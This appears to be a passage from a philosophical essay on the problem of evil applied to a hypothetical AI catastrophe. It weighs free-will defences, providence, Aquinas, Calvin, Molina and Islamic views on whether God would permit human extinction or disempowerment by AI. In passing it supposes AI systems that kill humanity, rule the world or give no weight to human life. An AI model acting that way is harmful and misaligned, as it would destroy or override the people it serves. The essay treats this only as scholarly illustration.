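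Hasker calls this a "moral kindergarten", in which people build their characters by arguing over Legos and God steps in before anyone gets hurt. Real kindergartens at least prepare children for a life without constant supervision. Reichenbach raises a dilemma for Sterba about the harm that God would still allow. If the harm is trivial, dealing with it does little to improve anyone's character. If it is serious, God has allowed evil so that bystanders can become better people, which violates the Pauline Principle.

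Reichenbach also doubts that God could prevent only the significant evils. Suppose we rate evils by severity, and God removes all those at level 7. The evils at level 6 would then be the worst that anyone knew, and people would ask why God allowed those. In the end God would have to run everything. This is a serious problem for Sterba, who needs to draw a line somewhere between the trauma of an abduction and a murder, but much less of one for a critic who asks God to prevent only extinction, since what counts as extinction does not depend on which lesser evils exist.

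Like Swinburne, both philosophers think regular rescues would make people careless. Hasker wonders whether people would ever have developed agriculture if food shortages had never threatened anyone.

But a single intervention at the brink of extinction, disguised as an accident, might satisfy a critic with the narrower requirement. It is hard to see how this would make anyone careless, since a rescue that nobody notices gives people no reason to expect one. Swinburne's objection about deception counts more against a permanent guarantee than against a single act.

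God might have to intervene like this more than once. The knowledge of how to build the system would survive the accident, and another company might try again a year later. After five or six deadly systems had failed at the last moment, people could start to suspect that somebody was looking after them and become less careful. God could avoid this with a different coincidence, such as an early fault that hurt nobody but frightened everyone into stopping and made them more careful.

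A better reply, from Reichenbach, is that people can expect rescue without ever having seen one. If they believe that God is perfectly good and all-powerful, and that such a God must prevent certain evils, they can infer that God will prevent those evils. So if believers accepted the argument that a good God must prevent extinction, some might leave the problem to God. That would be a large risk even if the argument were sound, because a God who intervened only at the brink of extinction might first let an AI system kill seven billion people.

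### Freedom that ends in the loss of freedom

If God permits extinction for the sake of human freedom, no human freedom will be left on earth afterwards. Defending this by appeal to the value of freedom is like defending an electorate's vote to abolish elections by appeal to the value of voting.

A defender could say that freedom should be respected rather than maximised. Reitan's idea that God has a strict duty to respect people's choices would fit this reply. The reply makes the position consistent, but the position then depends entirely on that duty, and God would presumably have duties to the victims as well.

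Another reply is that human freedom will have been worth having even if it ends. Coughlan (1987), in *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy*, argues that a theodicy of this kind requires only that good outweighs evil on the whole. Human history might pass that test even if it stopped next year. A good life does not become worthless when the person dies, and neither would thousands of years of free choices if humanity died out. That is a reasonable defence of God's decision to create free people. But by the time a company is about to release a fatal system, the good of past freedom already exists, and God can keep it whether or not humanity survives. It therefore gives God no reason to let humanity end.

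Christians may answer that human freedom continues after death. But *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil* (Cohen, 2025) points out that, in the last chapter of Augustine's *City of God*, people in heaven cannot do wrong. The free-will defence values the freedom to do either right or wrong, so on Augustine's view extinction would end that freedom for everyone who was saved.

Hasker thinks God has a responsibility to maintain an environment in which people can and must make free choices that matter morally, and he uses this to explain why God does not block every evil. He does not discuss extinction, but an earth without people would not be such an environment, so the same responsibility seems to give God a reason to prevent human extinction.

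By permitting the catastrophe, God would also sacrifice the freedom of many people to preserve that of a few. Sterba argues that whenever God prevents a horrendous result by limiting a wrongdoer's freedom, God secures a more important freedom for the victim. So if freedom is all that matters, God should side with the victims. If God prevented an AI catastrophe, perhaps a few hundred people would lose the freedom to complete one project, while eight billion would keep their freedom to act at all.

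People who would have been born later would also miss out on freedom, though it is less clear that God would wrong them. Hasker doubts that future generations, who may never exist, have rights against us now, but Sterba thinks they do. Extinction is an awkward case for Sterba, because the people whose rights God had violated would never exist. Hasker's view may handle this case better, because he thinks we have a responsibility to preserve the earth for future generations whether or not they have a right to it, and God could have a similar responsibility.

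As for the victims who do exist, Swinburne thinks it is good for a person to be of use, even by suffering for someone else's benefit. Ekstrom (2021), in *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom*, finds this view morally abhorrent when applied to people who suffer torture, sexual abuse or slavery. Coetsee (2022), in *In Answer to the Pauline Principle*, suggests that victims might reasonably consent to their suffering if God could not secure some greater good without it and also compensated them with heavenly comforts. Coetsee thinks protecting a morally important kind of free will may require such a trade-off.

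Someone who died in a war might accept this on learning that other people were still free, but someone who died in an AI catastrophe would learn that nobody was. They might still consent for the sake of the freedom people had enjoyed until then, but they could fairly ask why God had not both protected that freedom and stopped the system. People who were never born could not consent or be comforted.

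Disempowerment seems milder than extinction, but it may be harder for the free-will defence to explain. If kindly AI systems corrected every serious mistake, humanity would be living in Hasker's kindergarten. Hasker thinks God has good reason not to run such a place. It would be strange if God held back for that reason and so let a company set up a permanent one, when a single intervention could have prevented it. Extinction would at least not leave people living in the condition that God was trying to avoid.

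Disempowered people would still keep many private choices, such as whom to marry and whether to forgive a brother. If these are the choices that give freedom its value, disempowerment is a much smaller loss than extinction. But a defender who says this can no longer argue that private choices are not enough and that God therefore had to let humanity decide its own future.

### Why God would give people such powers

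Ekstrom agrees with Sterba that the evil in the world is incompatible with God's existence, but she thinks his comparison with a state concedes too much. A state must deal with people as they are, whereas God decides what they are like. She asks why a perfect being would create people who plan horrific acts and begin to carry them out, and then block only the last step. In the AI case, her question would be why God made people clever enough to build a fatal system and reckless enough to release it.

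She herself thinks we could have friendship, love and knowledge with only *compatibilist* freedom, the kind we can have even if earlier causes determine what we choose. God could then have arranged our psychology so that we developed without doing great harm. She also doubts that people need a world full of evils to make themselves fit for heaven, because God could have made them fit for it from the start. Plantinga would reply that compatibilist freedom is not really freedom.

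Cohen argues that, however that dispute is settled, God could have created people who act freely but never do wrong. All their free choices would be what Cohen calls *morally innocent*, like choosing which of two friends gets your spare ticket to a rugby match when neither choice is wrong or required. Cohen's argument is meant to work even if freedom requires undetermined choices and everyone God could have created might suffer from transworld depravity.

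The right choices of people who could have done wrong may be worth more than innocent free acts. But if they are worth twice as much, God could create twice as many innocent people and lose no value. To block the argument, a defender has to say that no number of innocent free acts, even an infinite number, could add up to the value of one free act of doing one's duty. That is a strong claim to make about an act as minor as giving away a rugby ticket when the only alternative was wrong.

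People with only innocent freedom might choose between two safe AI designs, but they could not knowingly risk everyone's lives. They could still make honest mistakes, and God would have to prevent the resulting harm in some other way. Cohen thinks an omnipotent being could do this.

Swinburne holds that freedom is better when it includes the possibility of serious wrongdoing. Cohen replies that freedom would then keep improving as our worst option got worse, and doubts that a good person has any reason to regret being unable to do greater evil. If Swinburne is right, people able to exterminate the species with AI would have, in one respect, a better kind of freedom than people had in 1900, but it is hard to imagine a decent person in 1900 regretting that they lacked it.

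A defender might say that deserving praise is what matters, and that nobody deserves praise for doing right unless they could have done wrong. Cohen answers that an action can also reflect well on someone by showing what they stand for. If you help Alex when you could have helped Bob instead, your action still expresses your values. You may deserve another kind of credit if your only alternative was to harm Alex, but Cohen doubts that this kind is worth more than any amount of the first.

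Cohen's second argument starts from what a perfectly good being would oppose. Mackie had pointed out that the goods believers use to explain evil have evil counterparts, as kindness does in cruelty. Cohen extends this to freedom, arguing that if doing right freely is better than doing it unfreely, then doing wrong freely is worse than doing it unfreely. Cohen also finds in Mackie the idea that a perfectly good being would remove evil however much good was lost as a result. Such a God would not create free people if even one of them would ever do wrong.

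This God would stop a company from knowingly releasing a fatal system, but might not want humanity to survive, because every further century would bring more wrongdoing. R. N. Smart raised a similar problem for negative utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever leads to the least pain, since it seems to recommend destroying the world. Cohen cites a reply to Smart by Knutsson. Even so, people who think a good God would have to prevent extinction usually think so because of the good that humanity might still have ahead of it, but this argument requires a God who would give up any amount of good to be rid of evil.

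## The view that providence rules it out

Sterba argues that a good God would have to prevent horrendous catastrophes, and concludes that there is no such God. Some believers start from a similar idea and conclude that the worst catastrophe will never happen. Tim Groves takes this view in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published in November 2026 by the Christian website Life, Hope & Truth. He expects human beings to come to the brink of extinction, perhaps with some help from AI, and Christ to intervene just in time. In *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism*, Reedy (2023) agrees that people should think carefully about powerful technology, but writes that "it is God who will bring this world to an end". If that is right, God will not permit human extinction, so nobody has to explain why God would permit it.

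### Why God's purposes might need human beings

A careful version of the argument runs as follows:

1. God has purposes for creation that will fail unless there are human beings on earth until God ends history.
2. God can stop any creature from ending humanity before then.
3. God will not let these purposes fail.
4. So human beings will not end humanity, with AI or with anything else.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. According to Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Thomas Aquinas thought that humans are the only bodily creatures who can know the truth about God. This ability makes them God's image, and it made it fitting for God to become a human being rather than some other animal. Without humans, the physical world would lose its most valuable kind of creature, and Aquinas thought the perfection of the universe depended on its containing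 many kinds of goodness.

Riedener uses these ideas to argue that humanity must not destroy itself, not that it can't. A believer could go further and say that God would never let his own image disappear from the earth. Riedener also considers whether Christ's redemption of humanity would have been futile if God let everyone die out only two thousand years later.

Aquinas's "impossible supposition", which the Catholic priest mentions in *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, does not seem to directly support the view that providence rules out such a catastrophe. The priest seems to have in mind a passage of *De Veritate* in which Aquinas asks what truth is. Aquinas holds that things would still be true if there were no human minds, because God would know them. The supposition he calls impossible is that there are no minds at all, not even God's.

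The argument from redemption is not very strong either. The redemption of people who have already lived does not depend on whether later generations exist, just as a lifeboat crew's rescue of two hundred people is not wasted if the boat sinks the following week. And if van Inwagen is right that every human being has an eternal future, God's image would survive even if no humans were left on earth.

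If God's image consists in the ability to reason and to know God, a sufficiently intelligent AI might have it too, and the physical world would not lose that image if humans died out. Riedener leaves open whether the universe might become more valuable if a more perfect form of reason replaced us. Groves would reject this reasoning, because he thinks human intelligence depends on a spirit from God, which no machine can acquire.

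### The creeds and the EA Forum exchange

The Christian creeds provide a better argument, because they imply that some people will be alive when Christ returns. The former Catholic who criticised the priest's article on the EA Forum relied on the line about judging the living, which is in both the Apostles' and the Nicene Creed. The critic also cited St Paul, who wrote that those still alive on that day would join the dead to meet Christ, and Jesus's promise that the gates of Hades would not prevail against his church. The critic ranks Christ's return with the atonement and the resurrection at the centre of Christianity, so the priest could not quietly adjust it as if it were a minor doctrine.

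The article already contained two possible answers. One comes from John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian, who held that doctrine can develop as long as its principles stay the same. The priest thinks that learning about humanity's power to destroy itself could lead to such a genuine development, while the critic thinks the change would break with a principle. Another commenter on *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, the forum post that contained the article, liked the piece but thought that Newman's theory was destroying Catholic orthodoxy and that the priest didn't need it.

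The priest also answers that God has not fixed the date of the end. He follows Christopher Hays and colleagues, who argue that the timing depends partly on what people do. Justin Martyr, in the second century, thought God was delaying the destruction of the world for the sake of the Christians in it, and Tertullian prayed for the delay to continue. But both were talking about when God would end the world, and neither suggested that people might end it first. A flexible date may even help the critic, because if God can choose when history ends, God can choose a time when somebody is still alive. The priest resists this because he thinks the end depends on humanity living up to God's will rather than failing to.

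In the discussion, the priest was optimistic that theologians could explain the failure of the species as they have explained the failure of individuals. The critic again objected that scripture foretells only the failure of individuals. The closest parallel the critic could think of for the species was Judas, whose betrayal Christ foretold. Theologians have argued about whether Judas was still free not to betray him.

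The critic has the stronger argument, at least against a Christian who takes the line about the living literally. But the line guarantees very little, since it would be true even if only a few hundred people survived in a bunker.

Particular biblical promises do not settle the matter. After the flood, God promises Noah never again to destroy all life with a flood. Bauckham, in *The Genesis Flood and the Nuclear Holocaust*, thinks this shows that God is committed to human survival, but not that God will stop people from destroying themselves, a possibility absent from the story. Riedener finds more passages that threaten extinction than promise a long future, and notes that in Revelation the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens vanish. Bauckham does not read the Bible's visions of the end as human self-destruction. Both writers want Christians to guard against extinction,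 yet they read the texts so differently that it would be unwise to be certain of either reading.

### Riedener on brakes and known misery

Riedener compares human extinction to road accidents. If every accident accords with God's will, that might comfort drivers, but it gives them no reason to expect fewer accidents, and they still have to stop at red lights and check their brakes. Riedener does not see why extinction should be different.

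A defender of the guarantee would say that extinction is different from a crash, because a crash does not defeat God's purposes for the whole of creation. Riedener answers that if all the misery we know of is compatible with God's providence, it must at least be possible that God would let us die out. This does not quite follow, because all known misery has left God with a human race to work with. A believer could accept that God permitted the Black Death and still expect God to prevent extinction. Our survival so far is no evidence that God would do so, though, since nobody would be here to consider the question if we had died out.

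Still, Riedener only has to show that extinction is possible, whereas Groves claims to know that it will not happen. Few believers in 1900 would have predicted that God would permit the death camps, so believers today should be cautious about predicting what God will not permit.

The nuclear age led Gordon Kaufman, a theologian at Harvard, to give up the guarantee. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), he argued that humanity was now responsible for its own fate and could not rely on God to prevent its self-destruction. In a 2000 article, *Re-Conceiving God and Humanity in Light of Today's Ecological Consciousness*, he wrote that it had become "increasingly implausible" that God would save us from ourselves. James (2025) explains in *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* that Kaufman thought belief in God's control of history consoled people and so kept them from facing the danger.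 He may have been right about this effect, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

### Whether anyone would still need to prevent it

Believers and their critics often conflate the claim that extinction will not happen with the claim that nobody needs to work to prevent it. Christianity Today's *One Cheer for Carl Sagan* (1986) describes a speaker who said that the world would not end in nuclear war because the Bible predicts a different ending, and who clearly implied that Christians need not do anything about the threat. The writer found "significant truth" in the speaker's account of God's plan but thought his practical conclusion thoroughly unbiblical. Similarly, J. D. Bauman, who directs a community of Christian effective altruists, said in a comment on Reedy's article that he trusts God to preserve the future of the earth and also does what he can to help stop its destruction.

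These positions are consistent, since an outcome can be certain partly because people will work for it. One commenter on the priest's post was certain, while typing, of finishing the comment, but still had to type it. God might guarantee human survival in the same way, by making sure that some engineer notices a fatal flaw and refuses to release the system. The engineer's work would still be necessary. Bauman, Dominic Roser and David Zhang make this argument in *All the Lives You Can Change* (2026). They say that we do not know how God saves humanity from extinction, and that God may do it through us.

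*Christians and effective altruism*, a review of the book, raises the good objection that if God is definitely not going to let humanity die out, work to prevent extinction seems to make no difference to whether it happens. If one engineer didn't do this work, God would find another. The reviewer adds that if Christians should do it anyway, in case God wants to use them, the same reasoning would support almost any work. This is awkward for effective altruists, who choose what to work on by how much difference it makes.

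But the reviewer also suggests how the work could matter. God might have to let civilisation collapse if that were the only way to prevent a pandemic that killed everyone. In the AI case, God might allow a war that destroyed the world's chip factories before anyone could finish a fatal system. People who had persuaded the developers to stop a year earlier would not have changed whether humanity survived, but they would have prevented the war. Also, even if somebody is guaranteed to survive, nearly everyone else could still die.

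Believers should also allow for the chance that they are wrong about the guarantee. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 10% without God's help, and a believer is 95% sure that God would step in. That leaves a 1 in 200 chance of extinction, and hardly anyone would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

In *Will History End in Nuclear War?*, Wigg-Stevenson (2022) objects on religious grounds to relying on rescue, because it "turns testing God into a survival strategy". He compares the traditional Christian view of history to a children's bowling party, where guardrails keep every ball out of the gutter. He believes that God won't let a nuclear war end humanity, but also that such a war definitely could happen and that people must do everything they can to prevent it. He admits that he has no satisfactory theory to reconcile these beliefs. They are consistent if "could" means only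 that people have the weapons to do it, but not if it means that God might let them.

It is harder to say whether trust in God should make people less cautious. In *Control or surrender*, Roser recalls that God told Gideon to go to war with 300 men when he could have had 32,000. Roser thinks stories like this encourage Christians to give up some of the control they could have. He suggests they might take full responsibility in what they do while trusting God in their attitudes, but adds that if they take this trust seriously, it must affect their actions somehow.

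In a footnote, Riedener wonders whether Roser means that Christians may reasonably check their brakes half as often as atheists. He thinks that position would be unstable, because God's existence should either leave the need for caution unchanged or remove it completely. That seems too quick, because trust can reduce the need for caution without removing it. Parents who trust a babysitter still leave a phone number, but they don't ring every ten minutes. However, Gideon had direct instructions from God, and no AI company can claim to have such instructions about its safety tests. Roser himself says that when people are less deliberate about doing good, the reason is usually thoughtlessness, not trust.

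### Whether a guarantee would cover disempowerment

Most of the arguments for a guarantee do not rule out humanity losing control to AI. The creeds require some people to be alive when Christ returns, but they do not require humans to be in control. The first Christians had almost no say in how Rome governed them, and Christians do not think that made their redemption futile. Jesus's promise about his church would conflict with an AI system ending all worship, but not with one ruling the world and leaving the churches open.

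The argument from God's image depends on what the image is. If it is the ability to know God, as Aquinas thought, disempowered people would still have it. Bauckham instead connects it with humanity's responsible care for the rest of creation. People who no longer controlled anything could not exercise that care, so a believer who agreed with Bauckham would have some reason to expect God to prevent their disempowerment.

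Christ's return would presumably end any disempowerment, but it could still last for thousands of years before then. Groves expects something similar, since he thinks a political leader and a religious leader will deceive much of the world before Christ returns, though he expects them to be humans, not machines.

The reviewer of *All the Lives You Can Change* concludes that Christians who work on AI should probably worry less about extinction than about gradual disempowerment and one set of values becoming permanently fixed. Anyone who is sure that God will not let humanity die out would still need to explain why God might permit these other catastrophes.

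## The view that God foresees it and permits it within a plan

A believer can trust providence without thinking that it guarantees human survival. Augustine thought that nothing happens unless God wills either to cause it or to allow it. On that view, humans could still destroy themselves, and if they did, their destruction would have had a place in God's plan from the beginning. Theologians who held this view disagreed over how to divide responsibility between God and the people who do the harm.

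Suppose the staff of a laboratory have good reason to think that their new system may kill everyone. The director orders its release anyway to beat a rival, an engineer carries out the order, and within a month everyone on earth is dead. God knew this would happen and could have stopped it. (Open theists would deny that God knew, and process theists would deny that God had the power to stop it.) None of the older writers had such a case in mind, so this report adds the example to their arguments.

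### Augustine on evil as a lack

In *The Enchiridion*, a handbook of Christian belief, Augustine defines evil as the absence of good. He compares it to wounds and diseases, which are only an absence of health. When a doctor cures them, they do not go somewhere else, because they were never things in their own right. On this view, called the *privation* theory of evil, God made everything that exists but did not make evil, because evil is not a thing.

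Augustine explains wrongdoing in the same way. In *City of God* he writes that looking for the cause of an evil will is like trying to see darkness or hear silence. The laboratory director's intelligence and determination are good in themselves, and so is the engineer's skill. The order is evil because it lacks the concern for other people that should have governed it. An AI system that planned very well but gave no weight to human life would also fit the theory.

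Augustine's theory that evil is a lack of good is about where evil comes from, and it doesn't imply that evil is unreal or any less bad. A hole in a boat is only a lack of wood, but the boat still sinks. The theory doesn't explain why God allows the lack, though, and failing to supply something can be inexcusable. No court would excuse a parent who never fed a child because the parent had only failed to provide food.

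Extinction is also an odd case for the privation theory. The theory treats an evil as a defect in something that exists, as a wound is a defect in someone's flesh. Taken strictly, it implies that extinction would remove human evils as completely as a cure would, because no humans would be left to have defects. A defender would have to say that the universe would then lack something it ought to have. Thomas Aquinas, who adopted the theory in the thirteenth century, could agree, because he held that a perfect universe needs every grade of being.

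### Aquinas on the limp and the pilot

Aquinas gives God a larger part in wrongdoing than the word "permission" suggests. In *Question 79. The external causes of sin*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that God causes every action in so far as it is an action, since no creature could exist or do anything without God. Theologians call this *divine concurrence*. When the engineer types the command, God is keeping the engineer in existence and giving the fingers their power to move. Aquinas argues that the fault in the action is still not God's, just as a limp is caused by a crooked leg even though all the movement in it comes from the power to walk.

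God would then be responsible for everything in the release except what was wrong with it, and the director and engineer would be responsible for that. The victims might not care much about this division, since God could have stopped the release. Aquinas accepts that a person can indirectly cause someone else's sin by failing to prevent it. He quotes the book of Ezekiel, where God tells a watchman that he will answer for the blood of the wicked if he does not warn them. But Aquinas says that a pilot who fails to steer causes a shipwreck only if he was "able and bound to steer", and that God is able to prevent sin but not bound to.

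Aquinas explains why God permits evil in *Question 22. The providence of God*. Someone who looks after one thing keeps out every defect he can, but someone who looks after everything lets small defects remain for the good of the whole. Aquinas's examples are that lions would die if no animal killed another, and that there would be no patient martyrs without tyrants. In *Divine Providence does not entirely Exclude Evil from Things*, he adds that a good ruler lets people act in their own way. That is true up to a point, but governments that leave people alone in most things still stop them from sending anthrax through the mail.

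Human extinction would be a serious defect, at least from where we stand, and Aquinas's examples from nature depend on species surviving. He says that one creature's death makes way for another's birth, which is how a species continues. He also reports an old opinion that God looks after perishable creatures only as species, because a species does not perish. Aquinas rejects this because he thinks God also cares for each individual. Neither he nor his opponents seem to have considered the extinction of a species.

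Aquinas could reply that the whole he means is the universe, which is much bigger than humanity. He does say that God sometimes directs an evil to the good of other people, or of the whole universe, rather than of those who suffer it. But if the universe needs every grade of being, losing human beings damages the universe as well as humanity. His best answer is probably that human souls survive death, so the universe would not have lost them.

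### Calvin against bare permission

John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, thought it evasive to say that God merely permits evil. In *The Instrumentality of the Wicked Employed by God*, a chapter of his *Institutes*, he complains that this makes God sound like someone in a watchtower, waiting to see what will happen. Robbers take Job's property with Satan's encouragement, yet Job says that the Lord has taken it away. Calvin concludes that God was the author of this trial and that Satan and the robbers were his instruments. Similarly, a judge who sends officers to carry out a sentence does more than permit it. Augustine had partly anticipated this view by writing that God permits evil willingly.

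In Calvin's view, God decreed the release, but the director is guilty and God is just because they willed the same event for different ends. Calvin borrows Augustine's example of a bad son who wants his father to die when God wants it too. Only the son is wicked to want it. Similarly, Judas and God the Father both handed Christ over to death. In the laboratory, the director wants to win a race, while God has some just purpose that the director knows nothing about.

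Critics object that it is unfair to punish people for doing what God decreed. Calvin replies that they confuse God's will with God's commands. God commanded people not to kill, and the director broke that command on purpose and cannot claim to have been obeying a secret decree. This is a good argument that the director is guilty, but a weaker one that God is not. A surgeon and a murderer may make the same cut for different ends, but the surgeon does not make the murderer want to cut, whereas Calvin thinks that God directs even people's thoughts from within.

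The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* compares God's complete control to a novelist's control over her characters. She creates them in the act of doing what they do, rather than pushing them about, and within the story they act freely. If God's control is like this, the director's order is both God's creation and the director's own free act. The encyclopedia uses the comparison to answer the complaint that God is too closely involved in sin, and it treats separately the question of whether God had a good enough reason. The comparison helps less with that second question, because we would think differently of novelists if their characters could feel pain.

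Calvin's account covers honest mistakes as well as crimes. He cites a law of Moses about a man accidentally killed by an axe, and takes it to mean that God delivered the man to his death. If the laboratory had been careful but unlucky, nobody there would have willed anything wrong, and the only purpose behind the deaths would have been God's.

This makes it important to know what the purpose was. A Calvinist cannot easily say that it was to protect libertarian freedom. Byerly (2017), in *Free Will Theodicies for Theological Determinists*, describes a widespread view among philosophers of religion that theists who believe in that kind of freedom are far better able to deal with evil than those who don't.

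### The catastrophe as judgment

The purpose Calvin mentions most often is judgment. He cites Isaiah, where God calls the Assyrian army the rod of his anger. In a gentler version, God punishes people by leaving them to the results of what they do. St Paul wrote that God gave some people up to a corrupt mind. Aquinas takes this to mean that God does not stop them from following it, just as we expose people to danger when we don't protect them. He also compares grace, God's help in knowing and doing what is right, to sunlight. A house with closed shutters is dark because of whoever closed them. Unlike the sun, however, God chooses to withhold light from people who block it.

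Managers at an AI laboratory who had driven out every colleague with doubts might eventually lose their own. God would let them continue, and extinction would follow without his directly causing it. The builders would be responsible for refusing God's help, but God would also be responsible for no longer offering it. A believer may find this one of the more natural ways to understand an AI catastrophe, because the danger would have come from something that people badly wanted.

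The difficulty is that most of the dead would not have refused anything. Augustine addresses this difficulty in *The Solution to Present Spiritual Enigmas*, a chapter of the same handbook, where he asks why God does not save everyone. The usual answer was that some people are unwilling, but babies cannot yet be willing or unwilling. If their squirming at baptism counted as a refusal, he remarks, we would have to say that God saved them against their will.

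His own answer was that God condemns only those who deserve it and rescues people only out of mercy. He thought that even babies share in the guilt humanity inherited from Adam. He held that the saved will understand only in the life to come why God takes up one baby and abandons another in exactly the same condition.

Many Christians now find this hard to accept, and it also undermines the explanation it was meant to protect. If inherited guilt is enough to justify the babies' deaths, God could have justly let them die in any other year, and what the laboratory did doesn't explain why they died. A defender might say instead that God is judging only the builders, and that other people die because human lives depend on one another, as children go hungry when their father gambles away the rent. Harm does spread in this way, but a judge who knew that a sentence would also harm the children would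 look for one that fell only on the father.

It is also unclear what such a judgment would achieve. Calvin suggests that God uses hardship to teach his people patience, correct their faults and wake them from laziness, or to bring down the proud and frustrate the wicked. Aquinas thinks God lets some people fall so that they will be humbled and healed. Extinction would serve only one of these purposes, bringing down the proud. After a permanent loss of control to AI, people would still be alive to learn from it, but within a century none of them would have had any part in the decision.

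### Molina and the world God chose

Some Christians who are not Calvinists also think that God planned history in detail. In *Molinism vs. Calvinism*, a debate between two Christian writers, William Lane Craig objects that James White's Calvinism makes God the author of evil. White asks what could limit the worlds that God can create. Craig draws his answer from Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit who thought that God could have complete foreknowledge and a complete plan while people kept their libertarian freedom.

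Molina held that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, although God does not decide it. He called this *middle knowledge* because it comes between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and of what is actual. In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1977) retells the Jesuits' favourite example from the Bible. David, staying in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will besiege it and whether the townsmen will hand him over to Saul. God answers yes to both. David leaves, so neither happens. God therefore seems to have known what people would freely have done in a situation that never arose.

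A God who only saw the future would find this sight of little use. Seeing the release could not help God to prevent it, because then there would have been no release to see. Molina's God consults middle knowledge before creating anything. Call the director's whole situation *C*, including the rival, the warnings and the state of the director's nerves, and call the decision to release the system *r*. God knew that

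*C* > *r*,

which means that if *C* came about, the director would freely choose *r*. God could not make this false, but God could have avoided *C*, by giving the director a slower rival or by never creating the director at all. So in creating this world, God chose one in which he knew that the laboratory would release the system. The director is responsible for the choice, and God for the situation in which the director made it.

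Molina also believed in concurrence, but he thought that God's cooperation in our actions leaves us to direct them. In *The reason is explained why it is not God but created free choice...*, he compares God to a man who makes swords, which other people can use well or badly. He then raises the objection that we blame a swordsmith who hands a sword to someone he knows will probably misuse it, and that God knows exactly who will misuse what.

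Molina replies that human beings are to blame in such cases because God's law commands them to care for their neighbours and keep them from sinning. He says that God is under no such law and has a good reason to test free creatures, because they can earn eternal life by passing. This might explain why God let the director choose, but not why the lives of eight billion other people should have depended on whether the director passed.

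A harder objection is that God might have been able to get the director to choose better without forcing anyone. A letter from an old teacher might have been enough to change the director's mind, or, if that failed, a sleepless night might have changed the engineer's. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, held that for any good free act, God can arrange incentives or inward help that would lead the person to do it freely. Adams thinks this very plausible for anyone who believes in middle knowledge. Molina himself taught that God kept Mary sinless all her life by such means.

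A Molinist can give Plantinga's replies, that perhaps nothing would have worked, or that no world God could have made had a better balance of good over evil. The first is hard to believe of a whole laboratory. We can't refute the second, but we have no evidence for it.

Adams argues that middle knowledge is impossible, even for God, because nothing could make it true that a free person would have acted in a certain way. Saul's character and intentions make it true that he would *probably* have besieged Keilah, but he might have acted out of character. Yet we all feel certain that the butcher would have sold us a pound of minced beef yesterday if we had asked, and Adams admits that this case perplexes him. If Adams is right about middle knowledge, God did not choose this particular catastrophe, but took a risk in making free people. This is only a partial defense of God, because Adams also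 thinks that God would probably have had better-behaved creatures on the whole by acting differently, and that freedom alone is not a sufficient theodicy.

### Whether God is bound by justice

Aquinas's analogy of the pilot and Molina's of the swordsmith both rely on the premise that God has no duty to prevent a disaster. Muslim theologians disagreed about whether God is answerable to a justice that humans could recognise. According to *The Idea of Justice in Islamic Philosophy*, the Mu'tazilites, an early rationalist school, applied human standards of justice to God's acts, while the Ash'arites, who became their main opponents, refused to.

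Oasis's *Muslims and Free Will* says the Mu'tazilites held that God does and wants only what is good for human beings, and could not justly punish people for acts they did not choose. They would say that the release was the director's own act, which God had forbidden and did not want. On their view, God would be responsible for giving the director the power to act, and must have given it for people's benefit. Since the victims are dead, any benefit to them would presumably have to come in another life.

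Al-Ash'ari, the founder of the rival school, thought this left God with too little control. In a passage that Sacred Texts reproduces, he says that people who believe in evils God does not wish are like Zoroastrians, who believe in one creator for good and another for evil. A director who could end human history against God's will looks rather like a second power. The Mu'tazilites could answer that God could have forced the director to obey but chose not to, so nobody had defeated God.

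Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 6.1.2, "Al-Ash'ari"* summarises al-Ash'ari's view that God is the supreme monarch, with nobody above him to command or forbid him anything, so nothing he did could be wrong. A later part of the same series adds that God creates the injustice of creatures, but creates it as theirs and not as his. People are responsible for movements like walking across a room but not for those like shivering with fever, and the director's order was clearly of the first kind. On this view, God would have created the whole catastrophe, and the only wrongdoers would be human.

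In a chapter that Majalla reproduces as *Fourth Problem Divine Justice and Injustice*, the philosopher Averroes calls the Ash'arite opinion very peculiar from the standpoint of reason and religion. If nothing God could do would count as unjust, then we learn nothing about what to expect from God by calling him just. An Ash'arite can reply that God would not be supreme if he had to satisfy our standards. This reply is consistent, and it resolves Mackie's puzzle by denying that God's goodness obliges him to remove evil. But it would resolve the puzzle equally well if God tortured everyone forever, and few believers would want an answer that also covers that case.

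Hart (2025), in *The Problem of Evil*, tries to avoid both positions from within Catholic theology. Hart argues that God is not a moral agent like us, since he does not develop virtues or obey commands, and that it is a mistake to call him "morally perfect". Yet Hart also holds that God is not beyond good and evil, and that his goodness is real, though we understand only a little of it. On this view God might well lack a pilot's duties. We can still reasonably ask whether a goodness compatible with letting everyone die is enough like ours to be called goodness.

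### Whether permitting differs from causing

Failing to prevent a death usually seems less bad than causing one. A passer-by who doesn't pull a drowning child out of a pond, for example, is not a murderer. God's position differs from the passer-by's in ways that weaken the comparison. The passer-by did not put the child in the pond, may not be able to swim, and might have thought that someone else was coming. God made the director, kept the director alive, knew what would happen, and could have prevented it without sacrificing anything.

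A closer comparison would be a manager with a thousand applicants for a job, who knows that one of them will burn down the building with everyone in it. The manager hires that one anyway and does nothing to prevent the fire. The arsonist is entirely to blame for the fire, since nobody forced him to start it. But "I only permitted it" would hardly excuse the manager, because one person's blame does not reduce another's. Even if Augustine, Aquinas and Molina all succeed in showing that the builders are guilty, God would still need just as good a reason for permitting the catastrophe.

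Calvin was therefore right that merely permitting evil excuses God less than people hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Molina, whose God knowingly and willingly creates a world in which people sin, just as the God of Augustine and Aquinas does. Molina's God has fewer worlds to choose from, which could matter a great deal if all the other available worlds were worse.

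If God permits the director's choice for the sake of some good, God need not intend anyone's death, and the deaths can be a foreseen side effect. The encyclopedia describes a suggestion of this kind, that God chose the whole world at once for its good parts and merely foresaw the evil that came with them. Someone who believes that the catastrophe is a punishment cannot easily say this, because then the deaths are part of what God intends.

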